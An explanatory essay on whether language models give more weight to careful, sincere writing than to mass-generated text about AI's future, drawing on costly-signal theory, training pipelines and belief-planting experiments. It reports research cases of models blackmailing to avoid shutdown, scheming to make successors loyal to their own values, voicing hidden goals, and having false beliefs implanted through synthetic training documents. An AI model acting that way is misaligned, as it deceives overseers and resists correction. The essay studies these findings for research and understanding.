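# Do language models give more weight to effortful, sincere writing than to cheap text about the future of AI?

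## The question, and how text reaches a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do from text that people wrote for other people. A good deal of that text is about AI, including news reports, research papers, forum arguments and novels featuring robots. In the last two years or so, some writers have started writing partly for the models, hoping to affect what later systems say and do. Some of them work slowly and under their own names, while others generate thousands of texts.

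Suppose a writer spends a year on a long essay about how the development of AI may go. She reads the technical literature, shows drafts to people who disagree with her, and cuts two chapters that turn out to be wrong. In the same year, someone else uses a language model to generate a million stories in which AI systems are kind to people, and puts them online. A company then trains a new model on a copy of the web that contains both. Which changes the model more? One intuition is that the essay does, because a good reader would give it more weight and a good enough model would do the same. Another is that the stories do, because the effect of training depends on volume and they contain far more text.

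Some authors already write with AI readers in mind. The economist Tyler Cowen announced in early 2025 that he had begun to think of himself as writing for AI, according to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*. Gwern's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* discusses how to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* lists several aims for such authors, including getting AIs to believe their arguments.

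In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook guessed that training sets held about a billion words of science fiction about AI, some 700 million of them depicting AI misbehaving. He estimated that, at a few dollars per generated 100,000-word book, $7,000 would double the amount of friendly AI fiction on the internet. He went on to produce 5,000 novels. According to *Silicon Morality Plays*, about 2,000 of the plot outlines were chatbot summaries of popular public-domain fiction, and 3,000 came from a collection of plot summaries. The generator added three random tropes each time for novelty. An early batch, which Silverbook invited others to experiment with, includes a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI assistant who is supportive throughout.

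### Where text gets in

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed in real text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that token more probable. The error for one token is usually measured as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that followed. The error is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training lowers the average error over trillions of tokens.

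Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the result to an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine, but prediction demands more than that comparison suggests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs the method of multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some representation of David's goals.

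The error formula has no term for the author, so a sentence that took a week to write is scored in the same way as one that cost a thousandth of a cent to generate. If effort affects a model, it must do so indirectly, either because developers select careful text and use more of it, or because the wording of careful text differs in ways that help prediction.

Training also happens in stages, and a text can enter at any of them. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models are a convenient example because the institute publishes every step of how it builds them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it from web crawls. An essay or story that a crawler picked up would normally enter at this stage. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics and code.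 *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first give the model sample conversations to imitate, then pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt is used to adjust its weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for post-training in the Olmo 3 family. An outside writer's essay is part of this data only if a developer includes it.

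Text can also reach a finished model through the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. The prompt is all the text the model is given when it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, any document the user pasted in, and any pages a search tool just fetched.

The same text can be a negligible share of what a model reads at one of these points and a large share at another. Silverbook's corpora, about a billion tokens in total, would be less than 0.02% of Olmo 3's pretraining data but 1% of a midtraining stage the size of Olmo 3's. A 30,000-word essay, at about 40,000 tokens, would be one part in 150 million of the pretraining data. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls any one piece of writing a drop in the ocean. In a prompt, though, the essay would fill more than half of the 65,000 tokens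 that Olmo 3 can handle at once.

### Recognising, repeating, believing, acting

Asking whether a text "influences" a model combines four questions. Suppose an essay argues that advanced AI systems will let people correct them. A model might recognise that the author was well read, careful and sincere. It might repeat the claim when a user asks about the future. It might believe the claim. Or it might act differently, and let people correct it. These effects can occur in any combination. For example, a model could identify a careful author and still give the opposite forecast, or repeat the essay's forecast word for word and later resist correction.

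A definition of belief should not rest on guesses about a program's inner life. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tests: whether the model uses a claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether the activity patterns inside the network resemble those for true statements. In one case, the researchers planted the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the right figure is about 350°F) and had the model write code for a smart oven.

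They planted such claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. One method was a persuasive prompt. Another was synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that take the claim for granted. They used 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Under the prompt, the model applied the false claim in its tasks but often abandoned it once a second model argued against it. After training on the documents, it mostly kept to the claim when challenged, except where the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but also identified it as false when told to criticise a text containing it. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, which a single question can easily miss.

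Training a model on statements about how an AI behaves can lead the model to behave that way, even without examples of the behavior. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, though the training had contained no examples of it doing so.

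### How researchers test dispositions

A model's disposition is its tendency to act in a certain way across situations. The easy way to measure one is with multiple-choice scenarios. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 4,174 of these in *Alignment Pretraining* to compare models they had trained on different amounts of text about good and bad AIs. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor. It can use techniques that make the successor adopt the goals in the developers' specification, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's current values while evaluators see what looks like compliance. The bad option in each scenario offers something useful for almost any goal, such as resources or survival, so there is a reason to pick it. The researchers put every question in eight formats, covering both orders of the two answers, and reported how often the model picked the bad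 one.

This works on small models and yields a clean percentage, but it measures the model's prediction of how an AI assistant would behave, and such predictions are an unreliable guide to behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve model configurations how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pushback, then measured how often they did. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were shown the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. In *AgentHabit* (2026), models chose "explicit admission" as their typical way of handling their own mistakes in 96.4% of responses, but in actual tasks they did so 22.9% of the time.

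The same gap appears when humans judge the models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), observers saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with what the observers saw. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), however, finds that self-reports predict behaviour substantially when the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation. That design cannot distinguish a lasting disposition from a model staying consistent with what it just wrote.

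Some researchers therefore test how models respond to realistic requests. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had models write free-form answers to people's requests for advice, then had another model classify which of two actions each answer recommended. Models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive action.

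A staged dilemma goes further by giving the model something to lose. In the best-known example, from Anthropic, the model handles email for an invented company and learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Researchers look at whether the model writes a threatening message, rather than asking it what an AI should do. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. These scenarios take a lot of work to build, and a capable model may notice that they are staged, but they still come closer to real behavior than a choice between A and B.

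### Why text about AI is a special case

Some people worry that writing about dangerous AI could help to produce it. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, gave this worry its current name, "self-fulfilling misalignment", in March 2025. An AI is misaligned when its goals or conduct depart from what its developers intend. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), Turner hypothesized that text depicting badly behaved AI makes models trained on it behave badly. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes a loop in which people produce stories about how AI behaves, the stories become training data, and the data shape how AI behaves. "Hyperstition" is a coined word for a fiction that makes itself true.

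Turner told a reporter that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues have since run controlled pretraining experiments on it. If stories about treacherous machines make models worse, stories about kind ones should make them better, which is what Silverbook is betting on.

Unlike most claims in a training set, claims about the future of AI can't be checked yet. If one page gives the boiling point of water as 50°C, thousands of others contradict it, but a prediction of gentle AI systems in 2040 isn't contradicted in this way. Slocum and colleagues had trouble planting falsehoods that contradicted settled knowledge, and little settled knowledge contradicts a forecast about AI. The forecast therefore has to be judged by its plausibility and its author's credibility, so the author's knowledge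 and honesty ought to count for more here than they do for claims about water.

These claims also describe the model that reads them. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, post-training establishes early on that the Assistant is an AI, so the model fills in the character from the AIs in its training text. As evidence, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock motive in stories of AI takeover, and they think post-training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged it.

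If Marks and colleagues are right, a story can affect a model's behavior even if the model doesn't treat it as fact. *The Terminator* is fiction, but it still supplies a character the model can draw on. Even a careful essay that explains in detail how an AI might deceive its makers does the same. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Blandfort and Pawar's results are in slight tension with it. If a model's general picture of AI assistants drove its behavior, its answers about AI assistants should predict that behavior better than they do.

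### Effort is not quality

"Careful, sincere writing" combines several properties. Effort is the time, study and care an author put into a text, so two identical pages can differ in effort. Expertise is what the author knows about the subject. Sincerity means the author believes what they wrote. Quality is how accurate, clear and well argued the text itself is.

Effort, sincerity and expertise don't always occur together in writing. A retired engineer who works for fifteen years on a 900-page method for squaring the circle is sincere and has put in enormous effort, but he lacks expertise and the method is worthless. A forger who labours for months over a clumsy fake diary shows effort without sincerity or expertise. A virologist who answers a stranger's question in two lines from her phone draws on decades of expertise, but the reply takes her thirty seconds. If she dashes off an endorsement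 of a product she privately thinks useless, she still has her expertise but shows neither effort nor sincerity. The American Scholar describes public relations people who now structure their text so that chatbots will pick it up. They may be skilled and hard-working, but they write what the client wants.

A language model can write a correct, readable explanation of the tides in a few seconds, so text can be good without much effort or a sincere author. Someone who posts "AI will be fine, I just know it" is sincere, but the post shows neither effort nor quality. Silverbook is a mixed case. His purpose is earnest and he is open about it, even saying that any plan that depends on the internet being nice is already doomed. But his novels cost a few dollars each, and because they are fiction, they make no claims for him to believe or disbelieve.

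The year-long essay and the million stories differ in all of these respects, and also in genre, length and number. If the essay changed a model more, the reason might be its arguments, the reputation of the site that published it, or the fact that it was not fiction. To show that effort was the reason, an experimenter would need two texts of equal quality, one written with much more effort than the other, and something in the texts themselves that a model could use to tell them apart.

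## What the theory of costly signals predicts

A reader who can't check a claim may still learn something from what the author had to give up to make it. In the 1970s an economist and a biologist separately proposed that such sacrifices can make a message believable. This works in fewer cases than the intuition that hard work deserves attention would suggest.

### Spence's graduates

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who must hire people before learning how good they are. Asking the applicants doesn't help, because they would all say they are able. But the employer can see their education, which costs money, takes time and causes mental strain.

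In Spence's example, workers in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a Group I worker *y* but a Group II worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *T*, and 1 to everyone else. Education short of *T* or beyond it adds cost without raising pay, so each worker gets either *T* or none. Group I workers choose none if 2 − *T* is less than 1, so *T* must be above 1. Group II workers choose *T* if 2 − *T*/2 is more than 1, so *T* must be below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only Group II workers get an education. The employer is then right to expect that educated workers are worth 2, and has no reason to change the pay rule. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

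Schooling teaches nothing in this example, so Group II workers are worth 2 to the employer with or without it. Their diplomas are informative only because Group I workers find them too expensive. Signalling can even leave all the workers worse off. If the groups are equally large and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, Group I workers get 1 and Group II workers get 2 minus a schooling cost of more than 0.5, so both groups get less than 1.5.

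The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that a peacock's tail attracts mates because it is a handicap. The tail is heavy and conspicuous, so a male that survives with a large one must be in good condition. Early mathematical models by other biologists did not support the idea, but in 1990 Alan Grafen published one that did. In his model, males choose how much to display and females choose how to respond. Honest display is stable if a small increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one.

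In both theories, the signal must cost qualified and unqualified senders different amounts. Let *b* be the benefit of convincing the audience that one has the hidden quality. A signal separates the two types if it costs the qualified sender less than *b* and the unqualified sender more. (In Spence's example *b* is 1, the gap between the two wages.) If it costs both less than *b*, both send it, and if it costs both more, neither does.

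A signal can meet this condition even if it takes the qualified sender little effort. A virologist might need only thirty seconds to write a two-line answer to a stranger's question. Before chatbots, someone with no training might have needed a week in a library to write the same answer, which made the virologist's reply a costly signal of expertise. Conversely, a task that is equally tedious for everyone, such as copying out an essay by hand, doesn't show who understands the essay.

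### When faking gets cheap

Suppose any writer would work up to 200 hours to gain a reputation as an expert on AI. A serious essay takes an informed writer 50 hours and an uninformed writer 400, because the uninformed writer has to learn the field first. Only the informed writer writes one, so readers can trust the essay as a sign of knowledge. Then a language model lets the uninformed writer produce a passable imitation in two hours. Now both write, and a reader who can't tell their essays apart can't use them to judge who is informed. This outcome, called pooling, occurs whether or not the model also saves the informed writer time.

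The collapse can be gradual. If a new technology cuts the cost of education for Spence's Group I from *y* to *ky*, where *k* is less than 1, the threshold must lie between 1/*k* and 2. At *k* = 0.6, an employer who used to require *y* = 1.5 finds that everyone has it, and must require at least 1.67. At *k* = 0.5, no threshold works. Readers of essays could raise their standards in the same way. Instead of fluent prose, they might look for original data or interviews, so long as these remain harder for the uninformed to fake.

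A writing tool could also make a signal more informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about a paper of the same name, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI makes skill harder to detect under some conditions and easier under others. Under Spence's condition, the result depends on whose costs fall more. If experts can use a language model to do analyses that novices with the same model can't, the difference between their costs grows.

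In Spence's model, the employer finds out what a worker is worth after hiring them and corrects its beliefs about diplomas. A reader who trusts an essay about AI in 2040 will wait years to find out whether it was right, and could keep trusting that kind of writing long after it stopped being a reliable signal.

### Talk that costs nothing

Most statements are as easy to make when they are false as when they are true. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such statements, known as "cheap talk", can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and has slightly different goals from the listener's.

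Suppose a researcher knows how safe an AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her readers don't know, and consider every value equally likely. She likes the project and wants them to rate it 0.1 higher than the truth. If they believed exact figures, she would add 0.1 to hers, so they can't take such figures at face value. A vaguer report can still be honest. If she states only whether the system is above or below 0.3, readers who hear "below" will estimate 0.15, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "above" will estimate 0.65. When the truth is exactly 0.3, she wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. She prefers the low estimate when the truth is below 0.3 and the high one when it is above, so she has no reason to lie.

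A larger bias makes the best honest report less informative. In the version of the model in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a graduate course at MIT, a speaker with a bias of 0.25 or more on this scale can convey no information. When speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything. For example, it takes a walker no effort to tell a stranger that the bridge ahead is down, but the stranger should still believe him. Even with shared interests, communication isn't guaranteed, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore every message and speakers therefore have no reason to make their messages informative.

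Even a speaker with an obvious motive can be informative about some things. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants only to sell one of them and profits equally from either. Her praise for both is uninformative, but she can truthfully tell the buyer which is better. In his example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, an AI company's blog post might be a poor guide to whether its models are safe but a good guide to which of two is safer, if the company doesn't mind which one people use.

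*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from settings where people can lie at no direct cost to settings where they can withhold facts but can't misstate them. Most published writing falls somewhere in between. An author who has published under her own name for twenty years risks her reputation when she lies. Spence argued that job seekers, by contrast, enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, so the cost of education takes the place of reputation.

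### One essay and a thousand stories

Bayes' rule turns these ideas into numbers. A reader starts with odds that a hypothesis is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose half of the people who write about the future of AI are well informed, and that 40% of the informed and 10% of the uninformed produce an essay as thorough as a given one. That essay is then four times as likely to come from an informed author as from an uninformed one, so the probability that its author is informed is 0.80. If a language model lets 30% of the uninformed produce such an essay, the probability drops to 0.57. If it lets 40% do so, the probability is 0.50, and the essay is no longer evidence of whether its author is informed.

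The 0.80 is the probability that the author is informed, not the probability that the claim is true. If informed authors are right about this sort of claim 70% of the time and uninformed authors 50% of the time, the probability that the claim is true is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

A short text that favours a claim by only 1.1 to 1 raises an undecided reader's probability from 0.50 to 0.52. If many people write such texts, each having looked into the question separately, the ratios multiply. Fifteen texts would together favour the claim by slightly more than 4 to 1. A thousand would favour it by 1.1 to the power of 1,000, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ to 1, which is enough to overcome almost any doubt.

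The multiplication is valid only if each new text is still more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, given the texts the reader has already seen. Suppose one person, with one purpose, uses a generator to produce all thousand. After the first text, the other 999 are equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The whole collection may then have a ratio of 1.1 to 1, the same as a single text, and the reader's probability should stay at 0.52. If ten people separately decided to generate a hundred texts each, the combined ratio would be 1.1 to the power of ten, or about 2.6 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.72.

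Even 1.1 is too high for Silverbook's 5,000 novels about kind AIs. He announced his aim in advance, and he would have had the same reason to produce them if he expected AI to turn out badly, so they provide no evidence about the future of AI. They could still change a model by giving it a character to imitate, but the theory of costly signals doesn't cover that effect, because imitation doesn't depend on the novels being evidence.

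Sources can be independent without much effort, and effort doesn't make them independent. If people in a thousand different towns each spend a few seconds posting "raining here", their posts together make an excellent weather map. Scholars who each spend a year on a book, however, may all be relying on the same faulty survey. Independent sources also let a reader compare them. Wolitzky shows that a listener with two biased but informed advisers can sometimes get the whole truth by responding to any disagreement in a way that both of them would dislike. A reader can't use that check on texts from a single generator, because one person decided in advance what they would all claim.

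### What a high price doesn't prove

The separating condition compares a cost with a benefit, so it fails when the benefit is large enough. According to Hahn's *Synthetic signal identification in LLM datasets*, a signal is reliable only if faking it costs more than the faker stands to gain. A company that stands to gain a billion dollars from lenient regulation can easily afford to pay fifty experts for a year. Their reports may be as long, well researched and carefully edited as anything written out of conviction. A high cost therefore deters people who have little money or don't much care, but not rich propagandists.

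Hahn wanted signals of quality in web text that would take too much effort to fake. He scored 144,065 Wikipedia editors on how positive and complex their comments on article discussion pages were, and on how much they referred to themselves. To fake a good score, someone would have to build up a history of suitable comments. This was a reasonable defence against people writing the comments themselves, but a faker can use a language model to write complex comments in any tone with almost no effort, so only the age of the account is still hard to fake.

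Sincere people are a harder case, because they may work hard willingly and still be wrong. Spence counted mental strain as part of a signal's cost, and strain varies with temperament. The retired engineer may have enjoyed writing all 900 pages on squaring the circle. His fifteen years of work are good evidence that he believes in his method, but not that it works, since a competent mathematician would find it harder to keep going. Spence noted that a signal's cost can fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so the same diploma may be informative for some jobs and useless for others.

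The essayist who spends a year on the future of AI is better placed than the engineer. The year she spent is strong evidence that she cares about the subject. It is also some evidence that she knows the literature, if the essay engages with it in ways an outsider would struggle to imitate. But it is weak evidence that her forecast is right, because experts who know the literature still disagree about the future.

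### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Job applications are a good setting for studying how a written signal fails, because employers spend money based on how they judge it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business, for *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and their 2.7 million applications.

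The researchers had a language model score letters on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood the goal, and four were more general, such as clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring criteria counted double, but a letter got no credit for them if it was nearly identical to another by the same person. The site's click records showed how long each applicant had spent between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half.

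Among the applications that employers had probably looked at, judging by their clicks, a letter one standard deviation better on this score raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Employers valued the tailoring, but the value they put on the general criteria, such as good prose, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the same freelancer spent longer on an application, the letter usually scored higher. Among the people hired, those who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent, but they could use the letter as a rough guide.

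In April 2023 the site gave paying members a button that wrote the letter for them. Letters written with it scored 11.88 out of 18 on average, against 5.16 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written letters, the ones that took longer scored lower. In the last four months of the data, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only $14.85. That figure covers applicants who used the tool and those who didn't, but again only applications that employers had probably looked at. The score no longer predicted whether the person hired would do the job well.

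| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of letters (0 to 18) | 5.16 | 7.50 (11.88 with the site's AI tool) |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Does more time go with a higher score? | Yes | Yes without the site's tool; the reverse with it |
| Does a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |
| Does more time predict a five-star job? | Yes | Yes |

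The last row fits Spence's account well. Effort was still a sign of a good worker, but the letter no longer revealed it. The letters' scores varied more than before ChatGPT, but employers cared less about the differences.

Other things also changed between the two periods being compared. Applications per job, for example, rose from 29 to 63. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the real market, the signal had lost much of its value but not all of it.

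*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same site and found that the tool made letters more tailored and brought applicants more callbacks. The letters of weaker writers improved most. An applicant can gain from a better letter even while the tool makes letters in general less informative. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models also improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but this brought no extra interviews because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by humans more, as the theory predicts if recruiters can tell which letters those are.

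Readers who can't tell whether a text took effort may judge it by its author instead. *When Fluency Is Free*, a forum post, argues that fluent writing used to imply that someone had at least thought about what to say, and that readers now fall back on authors they already know. This would keep well-known writers from being crowded out by low-effort text, but an unknown writer with a careful essay would lose her main way of being noticed.

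### Hours on the label

People also respond to stated effort when the work itself is the same. In *The effort heuristic*, Kruger and colleagues (2004) told some participants that a poem had taken 4 hours to write and others that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In a second experiment, participants compared two paintings and tended to prefer whichever one had supposedly taken 26 hours instead of 4. People who considered themselves art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. In a third experiment, with pictures of medieval arms and armour, the stated hours had more influence when the image was blurry. If that result holds generally, effort should matter most where quality is hardest to judge, as with forecasts about AI.

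The evidence for the heuristic is weaker than its fame suggests. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. They found the effect with the paintings but not with the poem, and a revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, had already found that participants took effort as a sign of quality when prompted to think that good art takes effort, but not when prompted to think that it takes talent.

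In Kruger's studies, both groups read the same poem, and the experimenters told them how many hours it had taken to write. Printing "18 hours" above a poem takes no effort, and anyone could do it even if a chatbot wrote the poem in two seconds. By the definitions of Spence and of Crawford and Sobel, such a label is cheap talk about effort, and a reader should trust it only as far as she trusts whoever wrote it.

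## Why a text predictor might or might not discount cheap text

An employer who trusts a misleading cover letter may hire the wrong person, so the employer has reason to ask how it was written. A language model in pretraining isn't penalized for trusting misleading text. Its error depends on how well it predicts the next word, whether the text is true, mistaken or dishonest. Believing the better writer doesn't improve its predictions, although inferring who is writing does.

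### Knowing the author without believing the author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why a text predictor would learn about authors. People write to achieve goals, and their goals and beliefs affect what they write. A model that can infer from the first few paragraphs what sort of person is writing will predict the rest more accurately, so it can learn to make this inference without anyone labeling the authors.

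Suppose that 90% of the documents about some claim are careless and assert it with probability 0.9, while 10% are careful and assert it with probability 0.1. Documents that don't assert the claim deny it. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds does best by assigning an assertion a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its average error at that point in the text, measured as −log *p*, is 0.47. A model that can distinguish them assigns a probability of 0.9 in a careless document and 0.1 in a careful one, which lowers its average error to 0.33. Training therefore favours the second model, as long as the earlier words of a document indicate which kind it is.

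A third model might recognise careful authors but predict every document as if one of them had written it, giving an assertion a probability of only 10%. It would do badly on the careless documents, which are most of the total, and its average error would be 1.91. That is four times the error of the model that couldn't tell the authors apart, so pretraining would quickly remove this tendency. A good predictor continues a careless document in the same careless style, even when it recognises the carelessness.

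When a user asks an assistant about the claim, the reply has no human author for the model to identify, so the answer depends on which authors the assistant's replies resemble. The assistant asserts the claim 82% of the time if its replies resemble the whole collection, and 10% of the time if they resemble the careful authors. More generally, if the model gives probability *w* to the reply coming from a careful author, the assistant asserts the claim with probability 0.9 − 0.8*w*. In this example, discounting cheap text means having a high *w*. Nothing about pretraining should make *w* high, so a high *w* has to come from post-training or from the prompt.

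A high *w* protects the assistant from a flood of careless documents but makes it more vulnerable to convincing forgeries. If someone adds careless documents until they make up 99% of the collection, an assistant that follows the average goes from 82% to 89%, while one that follows the careful authors stays at 10%. Suppose instead that a collection of 100 documents contains ten careful ones, and a forger adds ten generated documents that all assert the claim in a style the model can't distinguish from careful writing. The assistant that follows the average goes from 82% to 84%, but the one that follows the careful authors goes from 10% to 55%, because half of the documents that look careful are now fake. This is pooling, as in Spence's job-market model, and the forger only has to match the small number of careful authors.

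### Does prediction favour the truth?

Because true statements fit together and errors often don't, truth might be easier to predict, and a model might favour it without any information about authors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch. Each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution the error generator could have produced and measured what share of the probability went to the correct solution rather than to these. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%.

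When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59% share, and smaller models showed no preference for it. (The preference looked much stronger on the usual test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. The same model passed that test 87% of the time.) When all the errors came from one consistent false rule, the correct solution got about 49%, and no size of model preferred it. In larger models, of up to three billion parameters, the correct share fell from about 55% to 43% once the models could learn from the problem which wrong answer to expect. In one exception, which Krestnikov can't fully explain, the correct solution slightly beat a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each solution.

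Random errors resemble the mistakes of independent sources, who each go wrong in their own way. A consistent false rule is more like coordinated text from a single generator with a single message, and learning to predict text gives a model little or no protection against that. These models are tiny, though, and arithmetic differs from testimony about the future.

### Which voice the assistant takes

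Post-training can change which authors a model's answers resemble. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) created something close to the two-author example by training a small network on equations attributed to four agents. Two agents used the correct meaning of each operation 80 to 100% of the time, and the other two 0 to 20%. From the network's internal activity, the researchers could predict whether it was about to answer truthfully, even for operations they hadn't used to calibrate their method. Prediction was harder when each agent was truthful about different operations, because there was then no group of generally truthful agents.

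They also further trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that tempt people into repeating misconceptions. On 164 new questions about unrelated facts, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the new ones, so Alpaca had probably shifted toward a truthful kind of author, which would be a rise in *w*. The size of the rise is less certain. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in this question set, which a model could learn as a trick, and on a second set of misconceptions the rate rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

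The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this from truthfulness to character as a whole. In its formal statement, pretraining teaches a model a probability distribution over characters, including various guesses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is then evidence that raises the probability of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the probability of those who would have given a different one. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it again in each conversation.

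The account explains some odd results. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. A model that learned to insert security holes into code without being asked began to say it wanted to harm people. The same code didn't have this effect when the training prompts asked for insecure code, since a helpful programmer would also write it on request.

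In the two-author example, *w* starts at 0.1. If developers train the model on four sample answers, each three times as likely to come from a careful author as from a careless one, the odds of a careful author rise from 1:9 to 9:1, and *w* rises to 0.9. The assistant then asserts the claim 18% of the time instead of 82%, although none of the four answers mentioned it. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

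*w* doesn't stay fixed afterwards either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how close they are to their default Assistant character, and describes a model's position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from the Assistant.

In text about AI, the characters matter as well as the author. The Assistant is knowledgeable and professional, so its statements about the world should resemble those of knowledgeable people. But it is also an AI, so its conduct may resemble that of the AIs in the training text, and a writer can create a vivid AI character with little effort or sincerity. The persona selection model therefore gives a reason to expect low-effort forecasts to carry little weight, but no reason to expect the same of low-effort AI characters. Marks and colleagues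 recommend generating stories about admirable AIs and adding them to the training data. They think this is especially useful for traits that rarely appear in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working with many copies of oneself.

### Gwern on text that models see through

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, expects low-effort manipulation to fail because models can recognise it, an ability he calls "truesight". Since 2020, people have tried prompts that pose as documents from the future, such as a 2040 paper titled "A Formal Proof of AGI Safety", hoping the model would supply the proof. According to Gwern, they usually get poor work or obvious science fiction. A good predictor can infer that the prompt was written in the 2020s by someone who didn't have a proof. He argues that a prophecy fulfils itself only if those who hear it believe it, and that as models improve,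 writers will find it harder to pass off invented accounts of AI behaviour as real.

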